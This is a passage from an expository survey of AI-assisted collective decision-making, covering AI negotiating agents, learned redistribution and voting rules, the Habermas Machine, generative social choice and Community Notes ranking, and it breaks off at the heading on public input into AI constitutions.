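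Anthis and colleagues report 68% and 82%, and the other two shares are calculated from their figures. The headline number for satisfaction is the most favourable of three. The fairness result is stronger because agents and direct participation did not differ significantly. However, "direct participation" meant one person talking to four machines. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, which none of them had experienced in the study.

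People whose agents were told to be less cooperative liked being represented more than other participants did. One participant, who may have had a milder agent, wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." If stubborn agents get better results and please their owners, everyone has a reason to ask for one, and the advantage disappears once everyone has one. The group would then have longer arguments and fewer concessions. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation of this kind. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent a fixed speaking budget, but they have not tested it.

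### From a sample to everyone else

Even if each model represents its person perfectly, the people with models are usually a small fraction of those the decision affects. Suppose a council considers 1,000 proposals, each of which half the town supports, and asks the same 25 residents about all of them. If opinions on the proposals are unrelated, the most popular one will typically have about 20 of the 25 in favour. The council will think that 80% of the town supports this proposal, when only half does and the sample happened to favour it.

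Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, studies when this happens. In the simplest version, every issue has two possible answers. Each observation pairs a randomly drawn issue with the answer of a randomly drawn person. From these, a method has to choose one policy that settles all the issues, including those that nobody in the sample considered. The policy's score in the sample is the share of observed answers that it agrees with, and its true score is the same share over the whole population and all the issues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two scores differ by no more than ε for every available policy at once, if the number of observations is at least

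(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

The constant *c* is unspecified, so the formula shows how the number of observations required grows, but not what that number is. *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of available policies is. It is the size of the largest set of issues on which those policies can produce every possible combination of answers. Multiplying *V* by ten requires slightly more than ten times as many observations, and halving the error requires slightly more than four times as many.

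The averaged Moral Machine model has only 23 weights, so *V* is at most 23, however many dilemmas a car might meet. If sampling error is the only concern, 1.3 million voters should be plenty for the driving system. A system that could decide every dilemma separately would fit its sample better but learn nothing about dilemmas outside it. A language model is far more flexible than the averaged model, so the same guarantee would require many more comparisons.

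Qiu also proves that sampling does not avoid Arrow's theorem. If each issue has three or more options and the group's rankings are unrestricted, then even with a very large sample, no method can meet versions of Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions and also reliably rank any two options on which the population is not evenly split.

The score counts agreement, so a policy can score just as well outside the sample as in it while overruling the same fifth of the population on every issue. The guarantee also applies only if the people and the issues are drawn at random.

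### Hasty answers, missing people and consent

Visitors who click through 13 dilemmas on a website may be giving first reactions that they would revise on reflection. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of this noise cancels out when the system combines many voters. This works for random errors but not for shared ones, like those Ghafouri and colleagues found among RLHF annotators.

Giving people more time is a better solution. One of the food charity's volunteers had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, and then answered new comparisons with that in mind. But reflection can also leave a person with two conflicting answers. A staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, while the model trained on her comparisons favoured short drives, because the comparisons reminded her of daily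 operations. She chose the model. If the researchers had asked her only for a rule, her vote would have gone to different organisations.

A second objection is that the participants selected themselves. The Moral Machine's voters were people who found the website and chose to answer. The food charity recruited by email, and all but one of the participants were white. The clients who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reply that clients usually know nothing about how the food arrives, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations could speak for them. They still planned to include clients later. Anthis and colleagues used quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, which helps, but all their participants came from an online survey platform.

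Separate models make some of this easier to correct. If a developer knows that old people are underrepresented, she can give their models more votes, as the charity did when it weighted its four groups. She can't do this with a pooled reward model if nobody recorded who made each comparison. But weighting can't add the views of people who have no model.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that one of the Moral Machine's creators said it was meant only to describe people's preferences, and that he and two colleagues then helped propose using the data to automate decisions. Somebody who answered out of curiosity has not agreed to have a model vote for her on whom a car should kill. The food charity's participants came much closer to appointing a proxy, because they knew what their models were for, inspected them, chose between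 two versions and had a say in how much each group's votes should count.

A human proxy can hear a new argument and report back, but a model keeps voting according to the opinions it was fitted to. In the study of agents, people who took part directly changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 for those represented by an agent. More accurate agents might not make up for people's absence, because participants' judgements of how accurately their agent had represented them explained virtually none of the difference in satisfaction between taking part directly and being represented. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend people's participation rather than replace it.

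No volunteer could consider over 100 food donations a day, so a standing vote seems reasonable for deliveries if its owner can inspect, update and withdraw it. There is also no time to consult anyone when a car's brakes fail, but there is plenty of time beforehand to show people the averaged weights, including those for gender and profession, and ask whether they accept them.

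## A redistribution rule learned from votes

The food charity's models voted on one delivery at a time. A group can instead vote on a rule that will settle many later decisions, such as how to divide money its members earned together. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that researchers at DeepMind trained to design such a rule. They rewarded it for winning votes, so it had to find a rule that most players would choose over a rival rule.

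### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, an amount fixed for the whole game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. At the end, they exchange their coins for real money.

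The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but the rule affects whether anyone wants to. A *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund into four equal parts. A coin put into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, of which the giver gets back only 0.4, so each player does best by keeping everything. A *libertarian* rule pays each player 1.6 times what that player gave, which removes the temptation but preserves the inequality. A *liberal egalitarian* rule looks at the fraction of her coins that each player gave:

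payout = fund × (her fraction) / (sum of all four fractions)

Suppose Ann has 10 coins, and Ben, Cara and Dev have 4 each. They give 6, 3, 1 and 0 coins, so the fund grows from 10 to 16:

| Player | Gives | Fraction | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Learned rule (rough version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 of 10 | 60% | 4 | 9.6 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Ben | 3 of 4 | 75% | 4 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
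| Cara | 1 of 4 | 25% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 of 4 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule pays Ben more than Ann because he gave a larger fraction of what he had, even though he gave half as many coins. The learned rule is broadly similar, but it pays almost nothing to players who give less than about half of what they have. In the last column, which simplifies the learned rule, those players get nothing, and Ann and Ben split the fund in proportion to the fractions they gave. The real rule is a neural network and has no exact cut-off.

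### Training on simulated voters

Testing every candidate rule on people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues worked in a loop that used simulated players. They first collected several thousand games that people had played under various rules. They then trained a network on these games to imitate a player by predicting how many coins the player would give next, based on what everyone had, gave and received. Copies of this network served as the simulated players.

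The simulated players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule paid relative to the coins that person started with. A simulated player therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where *d* is the extra amount that A paid the player over the whole game, divided by the player's coins per round. If A pays 2 coins more, a player with 4 coins per round votes for it 67% of the time, and a player with 10 coins 57% of the time.

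The rule was a second network. In each round it received the players' coins, their contributions and the fraction of their coins each had contributed, and it divided the fund into four shares. It had no memory of earlier rounds. The simulated players played one game under this rule and one under a rival, and the researchers trained the network for 10,000 steps to win more of their votes. The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament against a range of other rules, including mixtures of the three. New people then played under the learned rule, and the researchers used their games to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

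### How people voted

In the main test, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, without being told how either worked. The players then voted on which rule to use for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the learned rule's share of the votes at each level of inequality:

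| Coins of the other three players | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| All groups | 66.1% | 60.8% | 53.8% |

The published paper gives the last figure as 54.5%, because it counts 1,744 voters and the table counts 1,768. By either count, the learned rule only narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule, and in the most unequal groups most people voted for the liberal egalitarian rule. In the two most unequal settings combined, the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote, and Koster and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules.

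Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups with one 10-coin player and three 4-coin players, 62.4% of voters preferred the learned rule to the human referee. The referees were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and rewarded poor players too little for giving most of what they had. Players did not know which referee was human, and the researchers accept that some might have preferred a person if they had known.

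### Winning votes without losing contributions

The three poorer players have three of the four votes, but a rule that paid the whole fund to them would soon reduce their payouts. Suppose they have 2 coins each and everyone gives everything. The fund is then 25.6 coins, and each poor player would get about 8.5. The rich player would get nothing back and would soon stop giving, which would reduce the fund to 9.6 coins, or 3.2 for each poor player.

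Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated "rational" players instead of imitations of people. These players adjusted their contributions to increase their own immediate return. The resulting rule neglected the rich player whenever players had unequal numbers of coins. When real people played under it, the rich player quickly stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of people. The two rules were about equally popular when everyone had the same number of coins.

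The liberal egalitarian rule has a milder form of the same problem. If the poor players have 2 coins each and everyone gives everything, the rule pays each player 6.4 coins, so the rich player would have done better to keep his 10. He gains from full contributions only if the poor players have more than 5 coins each. This fits an earlier experiment with 756 people, in which poor players learned to give more under this rule, but rich players in unequal groups did not.

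The game therefore tests two parts of cooperation, since a rule has to win the vote and also make contributing worthwhile for people who may have voted against it. The second requirement restrains the majority here, because the poor players need the rich player's coins.

### Minorities, justice and discussion

A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. If three members of a group could vote to take the share of a fourth who contributed little, training for votes might well produce a rule that takes it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but reply that it is less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged are the majority, and that designers could add protections to the training objective, much as constitutions protect minorities from elected governments. This would probably help, but someone would have to choose whom to protect, and the researchers had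 presented voting as a way to keep AI developers, who may be unrepresentative, from having to choose the objective themselves.

The learned rule could also be unjust to someone in the majority. If Cara gave only a quarter of her coins because she needed the rest for medicine, the rule would treat her as a free rider. It receives no information about needs or about whether Ann earned her 10 coins. In the experiment, players' starting amounts were a matter of luck, which makes it easier to defend compensating them for unequal starts.

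Votes are limited evidence that a rule is just. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two rules. Their answers on fairness helped to predict their votes, but the best predictor by far was which rule they thought would make them better off. Koster and colleagues regard the method as a way to find proposals that elected people could then adopt or reject. They deliberately gave the rule no memory so that a simple chart of players' contributions and payouts can describe it. A policymaker could see from the chart that people who give little get almost nothing, and reject the rule for that reason.

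The players could not talk to each other, so nobody argued for a rule, promised to contribute or organised the poor players against the rich one. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which people cooperated more when they could talk, vote to exclude free riders or sign binding contracts. They say they are studying the harder case, in which a group has none of these tools. That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves open which rule people would choose after a discussion.

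The players, recruited online in Britain and the United States, also played for only 20 to 30 minutes and earned at most £8. A tax system lasts for decades, and taxpayers can hide income or move abroad. The simulated players can imitate only behaviour that the researchers have observed, and people change their behaviour when the rule changes. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) found that models of players trained on early games predicted later games progressively worse as the rule developed. The remedy is to collect new games after each change, which means trying unfinished rules on people. As Balaguer and colleagues point out, this is acceptable only where a bad rule can do no serious harm.

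### Later learned allocation rules

*HCMD-zero* removed the need for a strong rival during training. In each of seven cycles, new groups played two games, both under the current rule, and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only in how the players behaved, so the votes showed which results people liked. The rule then competed for simulated votes against a copy of itself.

The final rule resembled the earlier one but needed only about a quarter as many games. It became harsher during training. In one setting, three players with 8 coins each gave 2, and the player with 10 gave nothing. After four cycles the rule paid that player about 17% of the fund, but after seven it paid only 6.1%. In a test with people, it won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a lead just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

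Koster, Pîslar and colleagues used a different game, in which four players depended on a shared pool of up to 200 units. A rule allocated units to the players, who each chose how many to keep and returned the rest. The returned units grew by 40%, but if the pool reached zero, it could not recover. The researchers also changed the goal, training the rule to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes.

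Dividing the pool equally encouraged free riding, and only 5% of games reached the end with all four players still receiving units. Dividing it in proportion to what players had returned kept 60% of games going to the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under the learned rule, 65% of games reached the end, more than half of them with all four players. The rule typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also divided the pool more equally when it was fuller.

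The researchers then wrote a simple formula that copied this last feature. It mixes equal and proportional division, and gives equal division a weight of

(R / 200)²²

where *R* is the number of units in the pool. The weight is only 10% when the pool holds 180 units, but 32% at 190 and 100% at 200. In a direct comparison, a retrained version of the learned rule produced higher total earnings than the formula, but players preferred the formula. They considered it fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play under it again. In at least one experiment the researchers had explained the formula to players, which may account for part of its popularity. Still, the result suggests that the rule that earns a group the most is not always the one its members would choose.

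Much other research on learned policies does not use votes. In *Deep mechanism design* (2025), Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues use the title phrase for learning social and economic policies with neural networks. *The AI Economist* (2021) trained a simulated government alongside the simulated people it governed. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planner infers hidden traits of the agents it deals with and sets incentives to raise the sum of their returns. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) moves the shared pool to a network, where each member is also a local pool for others, and studies whether a learned rule can sustain cooperation there. Simulations let researchers try far more rules than they could test on people, but simulated agents can object that a rule is unfair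 only if someone has programmed them to.

### What a learned voting rule can guarantee

Democratic AI used votes to train a rule for sharing money. Other researchers train the voting rule itself. A *differentiable* voting rule is a function, usually a neural network, that turns ballots into a winner or a probability for each option. Its output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so training can improve the rule step by step. Researchers can train it to maximise some measure of welfare or to imitate a known rule, which is useful when the known rule takes too long to compute.

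A network that imitates a voting rule well may still lack the properties that made the rule attractive. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that networks could predict a rule's winners accurately and still often violate its defining principles, especially on unfamiliar kinds of ballots. One such principle is that an option must never lose because some voters moved it up their rankings. Checking this requires comparing an election with hypothetical versions of it, but networks are ordinarily trained on one election at a time. Violations may also occur only in rare or close elections, which hardly affect the network's overall accuracy.

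Testing every case soon becomes impractical. Three options have six possible rankings, so ten voters can submit about 60 million different sets of ballots. Designers can reduce this to 3,003 cases by building the network so that its output depends only on the number of ballots for each ranking, not on who cast them. But with ten options, each voter has more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and a complete check is impractical even with this symmetry. The redistribution network has the same kind of built-in symmetry, so it cannot favour a player for being listed first.

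When designers cannot build a property into a network, they usually penalize violations of it during training. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that penalties for breaking a principle worked better than extra examples of it, and some of the resulting rules differed from every known rule. Penalties make violations rarer but do not rule them out. The result can still be an improvement, because traditional rules also violate desirable principles. The review describes work in which trained networks violated them less often than traditional rules did on realistic ballots.

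It is harder to make a learned rule resist manipulation. Gibbard's theorem applies to neural networks as it does to any other voting rule. Researchers can train a network against simulated voters who misreport, but it may remain vulnerable to strategies that the simulation missed. The review's open problems include realistic coalitions of voters and ways to certify a rule's properties after training. Researchers have certified some learned auctions, but only in restricted settings.

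A computer could check some properties of the redistribution rule in every possible case. When one player has 10 coins and each of the others has 4, a round has only 1,375 possible combinations of contributions, so the computer could test whether any player ever receives less by giving more. If the rule also depended on previous rounds, there would be more than 10³¹ possible histories to check in a ten-round game.

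## Statements written to win agreement across a group

The players in the investment game could choose between two rules but could not propose a third. In many groups, by contrast, everyone has said what they think, but nobody has found wording they can all accept. Human mediators sometimes talk to each side in private and then draft a proposal. Language models can now draft such proposals, and researchers have paired them with voting rules that pick which draft to put to the group.

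### Predicting who will agree with a draft

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read a group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, given the question and that person's opinion. The system returned the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement.

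The food charity's models needed dozens of comparisons from each person, but this reward model needs only a paragraph, so it can make predictions about people it has no earlier data on.

Participants preferred the chosen statements to those of an ordinary prompted language model more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion from others in their group 65% of the time. In about half the rounds, members started on different sides of the question. In 41% of those rounds, at least one statement won some agreement from every member.

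Any group might agree with a well-written platitude. To test whether the statements reflected a group's particular opinions, the researchers secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the others did, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the group's opinions, though the gap is small enough that good general writing may explain much of the approval.

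### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) developed this system into the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The study involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

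Each member first spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. A generative model drafts many candidate statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a few candidates to show the group. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member then writes a private critique of the winner, the system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

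The main change from the earlier system is that the new one holds an election using predicted rankings instead of averaging predicted scores. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that averaging assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings limit the effect of exaggeration, but Gibbard's theorem still applies to the vote, and a member can also slant the opinion she writes.

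The election uses the *Schulze method*. A statement wins if it beats every other statement in a head-to-head majority vote. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. Near-identical statements do not split the vote if everyone ranks them next to each other.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one member chosen at random to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words to 105), but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising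 the opinions fairly or including the minority view. Because the mediators were amateurs, little can be concluded about how the machine would compare with professionals.

Members also preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two times in three. A further experiment with 245 people tested whether this was only because members had put in more work by then. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the critiques themselves helped.

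### Changes of mind and minority views

The researchers also asked members before and after the exercise whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed. If four of five members agree and one disagrees, the gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their agreement did not change.

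Opinions converged in a similar way whether the winning statement came from a human mediator or a machine, which suggests that something about mediation itself brings people together. Most of the time, though, members reported no change of view.

A mediator could also raise agreement by siding with the majority. To check, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight *w* in

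statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's position were 100 and the minority's 0, the statement would move from 71 to 64 after the critiques. Group members, however, more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

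Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a final test, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as before. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, and for making asylum easier to obtain from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of a full citizens' assembly, the participants did not hear from experts or establish facts.

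### A slate in place of a single statement

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, do not look for one statement that suits everybody. Their method writes a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict each other, in which each statement stands for an equal share of the population. It puts two kinds of query to a language model:

- A *discriminative query* asks how well a given statement captures a given person's view, and the language model predicts this from what the person has written.
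- A *generative query* asks for a new statement that at least *r* people in a group would rate as highly as possible.

The second query searches for a lowest common denominator when *r* is the whole group, and for a statement that suits one person perfectly when *r* is 1. To represent *n* people with *k* statements, the method queries for the statement that best serves *n*/*k* of them, adds it to the slate, sets aside the *n*/*k* people who like it most, and repeats with the rest.

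Fish and colleagues prove that with perfect answers to both queries, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means each person can be matched to one statement, with equal numbers per statement, in a way that rules out a certain kind of shared dissatisfaction. No group of at least *n*/*k* people would all give some other statement a level of approval that none of them gives the statement matched to them.

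Suppose ten residents disagree about cars on the high street and rate three statements from 0 to 6:

| Statement | Six residents | Four residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the street to cars | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| B: Keep the street open to cars | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| C: Make the street safe and pleasant for everyone | 4 | 4 | **4.0** |

A system that returns the single statement with the highest average rating, as the Habermas Machine's forerunner did, picks C. A slate of five has one statement for every two residents. The method picks A three times and B twice, so every resident gets a statement they rate 6. In practice, the slate would be five texts that give different reasons for the two positions. Five versions of C would break the guarantee, because any two of the six residents who want cars gone would rather have A. One A and four Bs would also break it, because four of those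 six would have to accept B.

The ranked vote in the Habermas Machine would pick A, which six of the ten residents put first, so the vote alone does not produce a compromise. The machine probably reaches one because most of its drafts are already compromises and because critics get a second chance to influence the statement. The slate describes the town most accurately, but it doesn't settle what the council should do with the street.

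In a revised version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report a pilot from August 2024. A hundred people in the United States described their views on abortion, and the method used the language model GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three supported a right to abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed unease about abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. Twenty people were matched to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one rated it below "well".

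The researchers chose the matching that gave the highest ratings, so these figures show the slate at its best. When they simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The more elaborate method did slightly better on average and was further from leaving a group out. When each slate was tested against statements from the other, the largest dissatisfied group had five people for the elaborate method's slate and nine for the simple one, both below the 20 needed for a valid complaint.

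Real language models also answer the queries imperfectly. GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of nearly one point on the seven-point scale. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors, and replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a slate with one short statement for each opinion would suggest an even split. Under the new guarantee, the nine get nine tenths of the words. In tests on drug reviews and on an online discussion about improving a city, the paper's system outperformed four simpler methods.

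Large populations pose another difficulty because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample of participants is enough if opinions have some structure. The sample must grow with the length of the slate and with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the measure of flexibility that Qiu also uses, but not with the number of participants. The Habermas Machine is also limited in how much text it can process, and Tessler and colleagues tested it only in groups of up to five.

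### Community Notes

In the Community Notes programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. X uses these ratings to decide which notes people see. Its method, *bridging-based ranking*, favours content that people on different sides approve of. Simply counting ratings would let the larger or more active camp decide.

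Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The number μ reflects how readily people in general rate notes helpful, and i_u reflects how generous this user is. The viewpoints of the user and the note are represented by f_u and f_n, whose product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the model has adjusted for generous raters and shared viewpoints. The model infers viewpoints from which users rate the same notes alike, without labels for who belongs to which camp.

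An early version of Birdwatch required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Suppose that μ is 0.2, that all raters are equally generous, and that their viewpoints are −1 in one camp and +1 in the other. Ignoring the adjustments described below, two notes might come out like this:

| | Helpful ratings, first camp | Helpful ratings, second camp | Overall | Viewpoint f_n | Helpfulness i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
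| Note P | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | **90%** | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note Q | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | **0.6** |

The 84% rule would publish P and reject Q. The newer model attributes P's popularity to its viewpoint and gives Q the higher helpfulness score. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if this score, i_n, is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Q would therefore appear under the post and P would not.

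Training minimises the squared errors of the predictions plus a penalty on large parameter values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) gives the penalty on i_u and i_n as five times the penalty on viewpoints. When only one camp has rated a note, that camp's praise could reflect either helpfulness or a shared viewpoint. The heavier penalty makes the model attribute the praise more to viewpoint, so a note needs approval from the other camp to score well.

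Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen this way improved readers' understanding of misleading posts, and that people who saw the notes were less likely to share the posts. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that anyone can check the selection by reproducing it from public code and data. But because a note needs approval from both camps, a correct note that one camp rejects stays hidden, and a mistaken one that suits both may appear.

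The model also captures only some divisions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X describes each viewpoint with a single number to avoid overfitting, and expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. A note could therefore win approval from left and right while dividing people along another line, such as religion. X has added models and checks, including one that rejects notes with a viewpoint score of 0.5 or more in either direction.

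The method also works on other texts. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) adapted the formula for work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, replacing "helpful" with "agree" to find statements that people on both sides supported.

### When the wording is vague

Statement C about the high street wins approval by leaving out the cars. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system that teaches people to look for consensus, gives a similar example. Many people may support the statement "the wage should be fair", but it scores poorly on quality because it is ambiguous. Agora therefore scores quality separately from support. Some of the prompts in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) also instruct a language model to pick a statement that addresses the substance of the topic and is acceptable to different sides.

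One statement in Bakker and colleagues' paper has this fault. Of three people asked about speed limits, one wanted them lowered, one wanted some of the lower limits reduced further, and one thought they were mostly fine. The system wrote that limits "are currently appropriate" and called for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding. It included the first person's reasons, pollution and fuel use, but left out their conclusion that limits should be lowered.

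Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out where members differ, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. The outside panel also judged the machine's statements clear and informative, which counts against the charge of vagueness, though a clear statement can still commit people to very little. Fish and colleagues avoid the problem by asking each person how well one whole statement captures their view. They note that spreading representation over several partial statements would produce slates of vague, inoffensive statements.

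Some critics object to the goal of reaching agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A commentary from Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Members of a Habermas Machine group never speak to each other, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the chance to build relationships. It also stops a confident speaker from dominating, which is an advantage when members have unequal status.

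### When the mediator has leanings

Members can vote on drafts, but the language model writes them. If it favours one side, every draft may lean that way. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in the citizens' assembly. Groups that received more statements on the "agree" side were not significantly more likely to move towards agreement. But the estimated effect was positive, so the test does not rule out a small one.

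*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) finds that when one language model with a slight bias edits or adds context to what many people on a social network write, the network can amplify the bias. A human mediator with the same bias would affect only a few groups.

Other work suggests that ordinary language models represent minorities less well than majorities. Researchers collected 1,000 responses on American tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), and asked respondents whether they thought most people disagreed with them. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented the respondents who thought so less well than the rest. This is compatible with the minority weights in the Habermas Machine, which was trained to win each member's approval and has a vote and a round of critiques after the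 first drafting. But it suggests that a council would get a worse result than the Habermas Machine's if it simply pasted residents' comments into a chatbot.

Fish and colleagues propose a check for important decisions. Participants would vote on the machine's slate alongside other participants' statements, and would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a subgroup that the slate had left out. This catches omissions even if nobody can inspect the language model, but it takes more of people's time.

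Some people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, and might change their minds if they did. A statement that every participant accepts may therefore lack the views of people who distrust the method. Reading and writing also take time, so *Habermolt* (2026) hands the discussion to AI representatives.

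### From words to action

All ten residents could sign statement C and still disagree about whether to buy bollards. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it is not, or use it to justify something the group never approved. Tessler and colleagues describe common ground more modestly, as shared information that can inform later proposals. On this view, the statement comes before a vote or negotiation rather than replacing it.

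Mediators can also work directly on the terms of an agreement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), buyers and sellers earned points based on the terms they settled on. When the two sides had different priorities, so that both could gain from a trade, they earned more in total with an AI mediator than with a human one. This may be because the AI mediators suggested more trade-offs, though the researchers say this needs further study. Points make it easy to see whether both sides have gained, but the residents have no such measure, and those who lose the argument about cars may have nothing to trade.

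Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper opens with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States. Patients, doctors and experts criticised the old rules in public consultations and eventually accepted a formula that weighs ten variables, a process that took 20 years. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds where the human mediators took minutes, but the kidney reform probably took so long because people had to decide how much each variable should count, knowing that any change would move some patients down the list.

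## Public input into the written principles of AI models

Developers specify partly in writing how their language models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its document a *constitution*, and OpenAI calls its own the *Model Spec*. Developers train models on these documents, so changes to the text can affect how the models behave. Since 2023, researchers and companies have tried letting members of the public write or amend such documents.

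Written principles are easier to argue about than a reward model, because people can't read the parameters of a neural network the way they read a sentence. Anyone can read "Choose the response that is most friendly", for example, and object that friendliness is out of place in a message about a death. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes written principles as more transparent than the choices of crowdworkers.

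### Collective Constitutional AI

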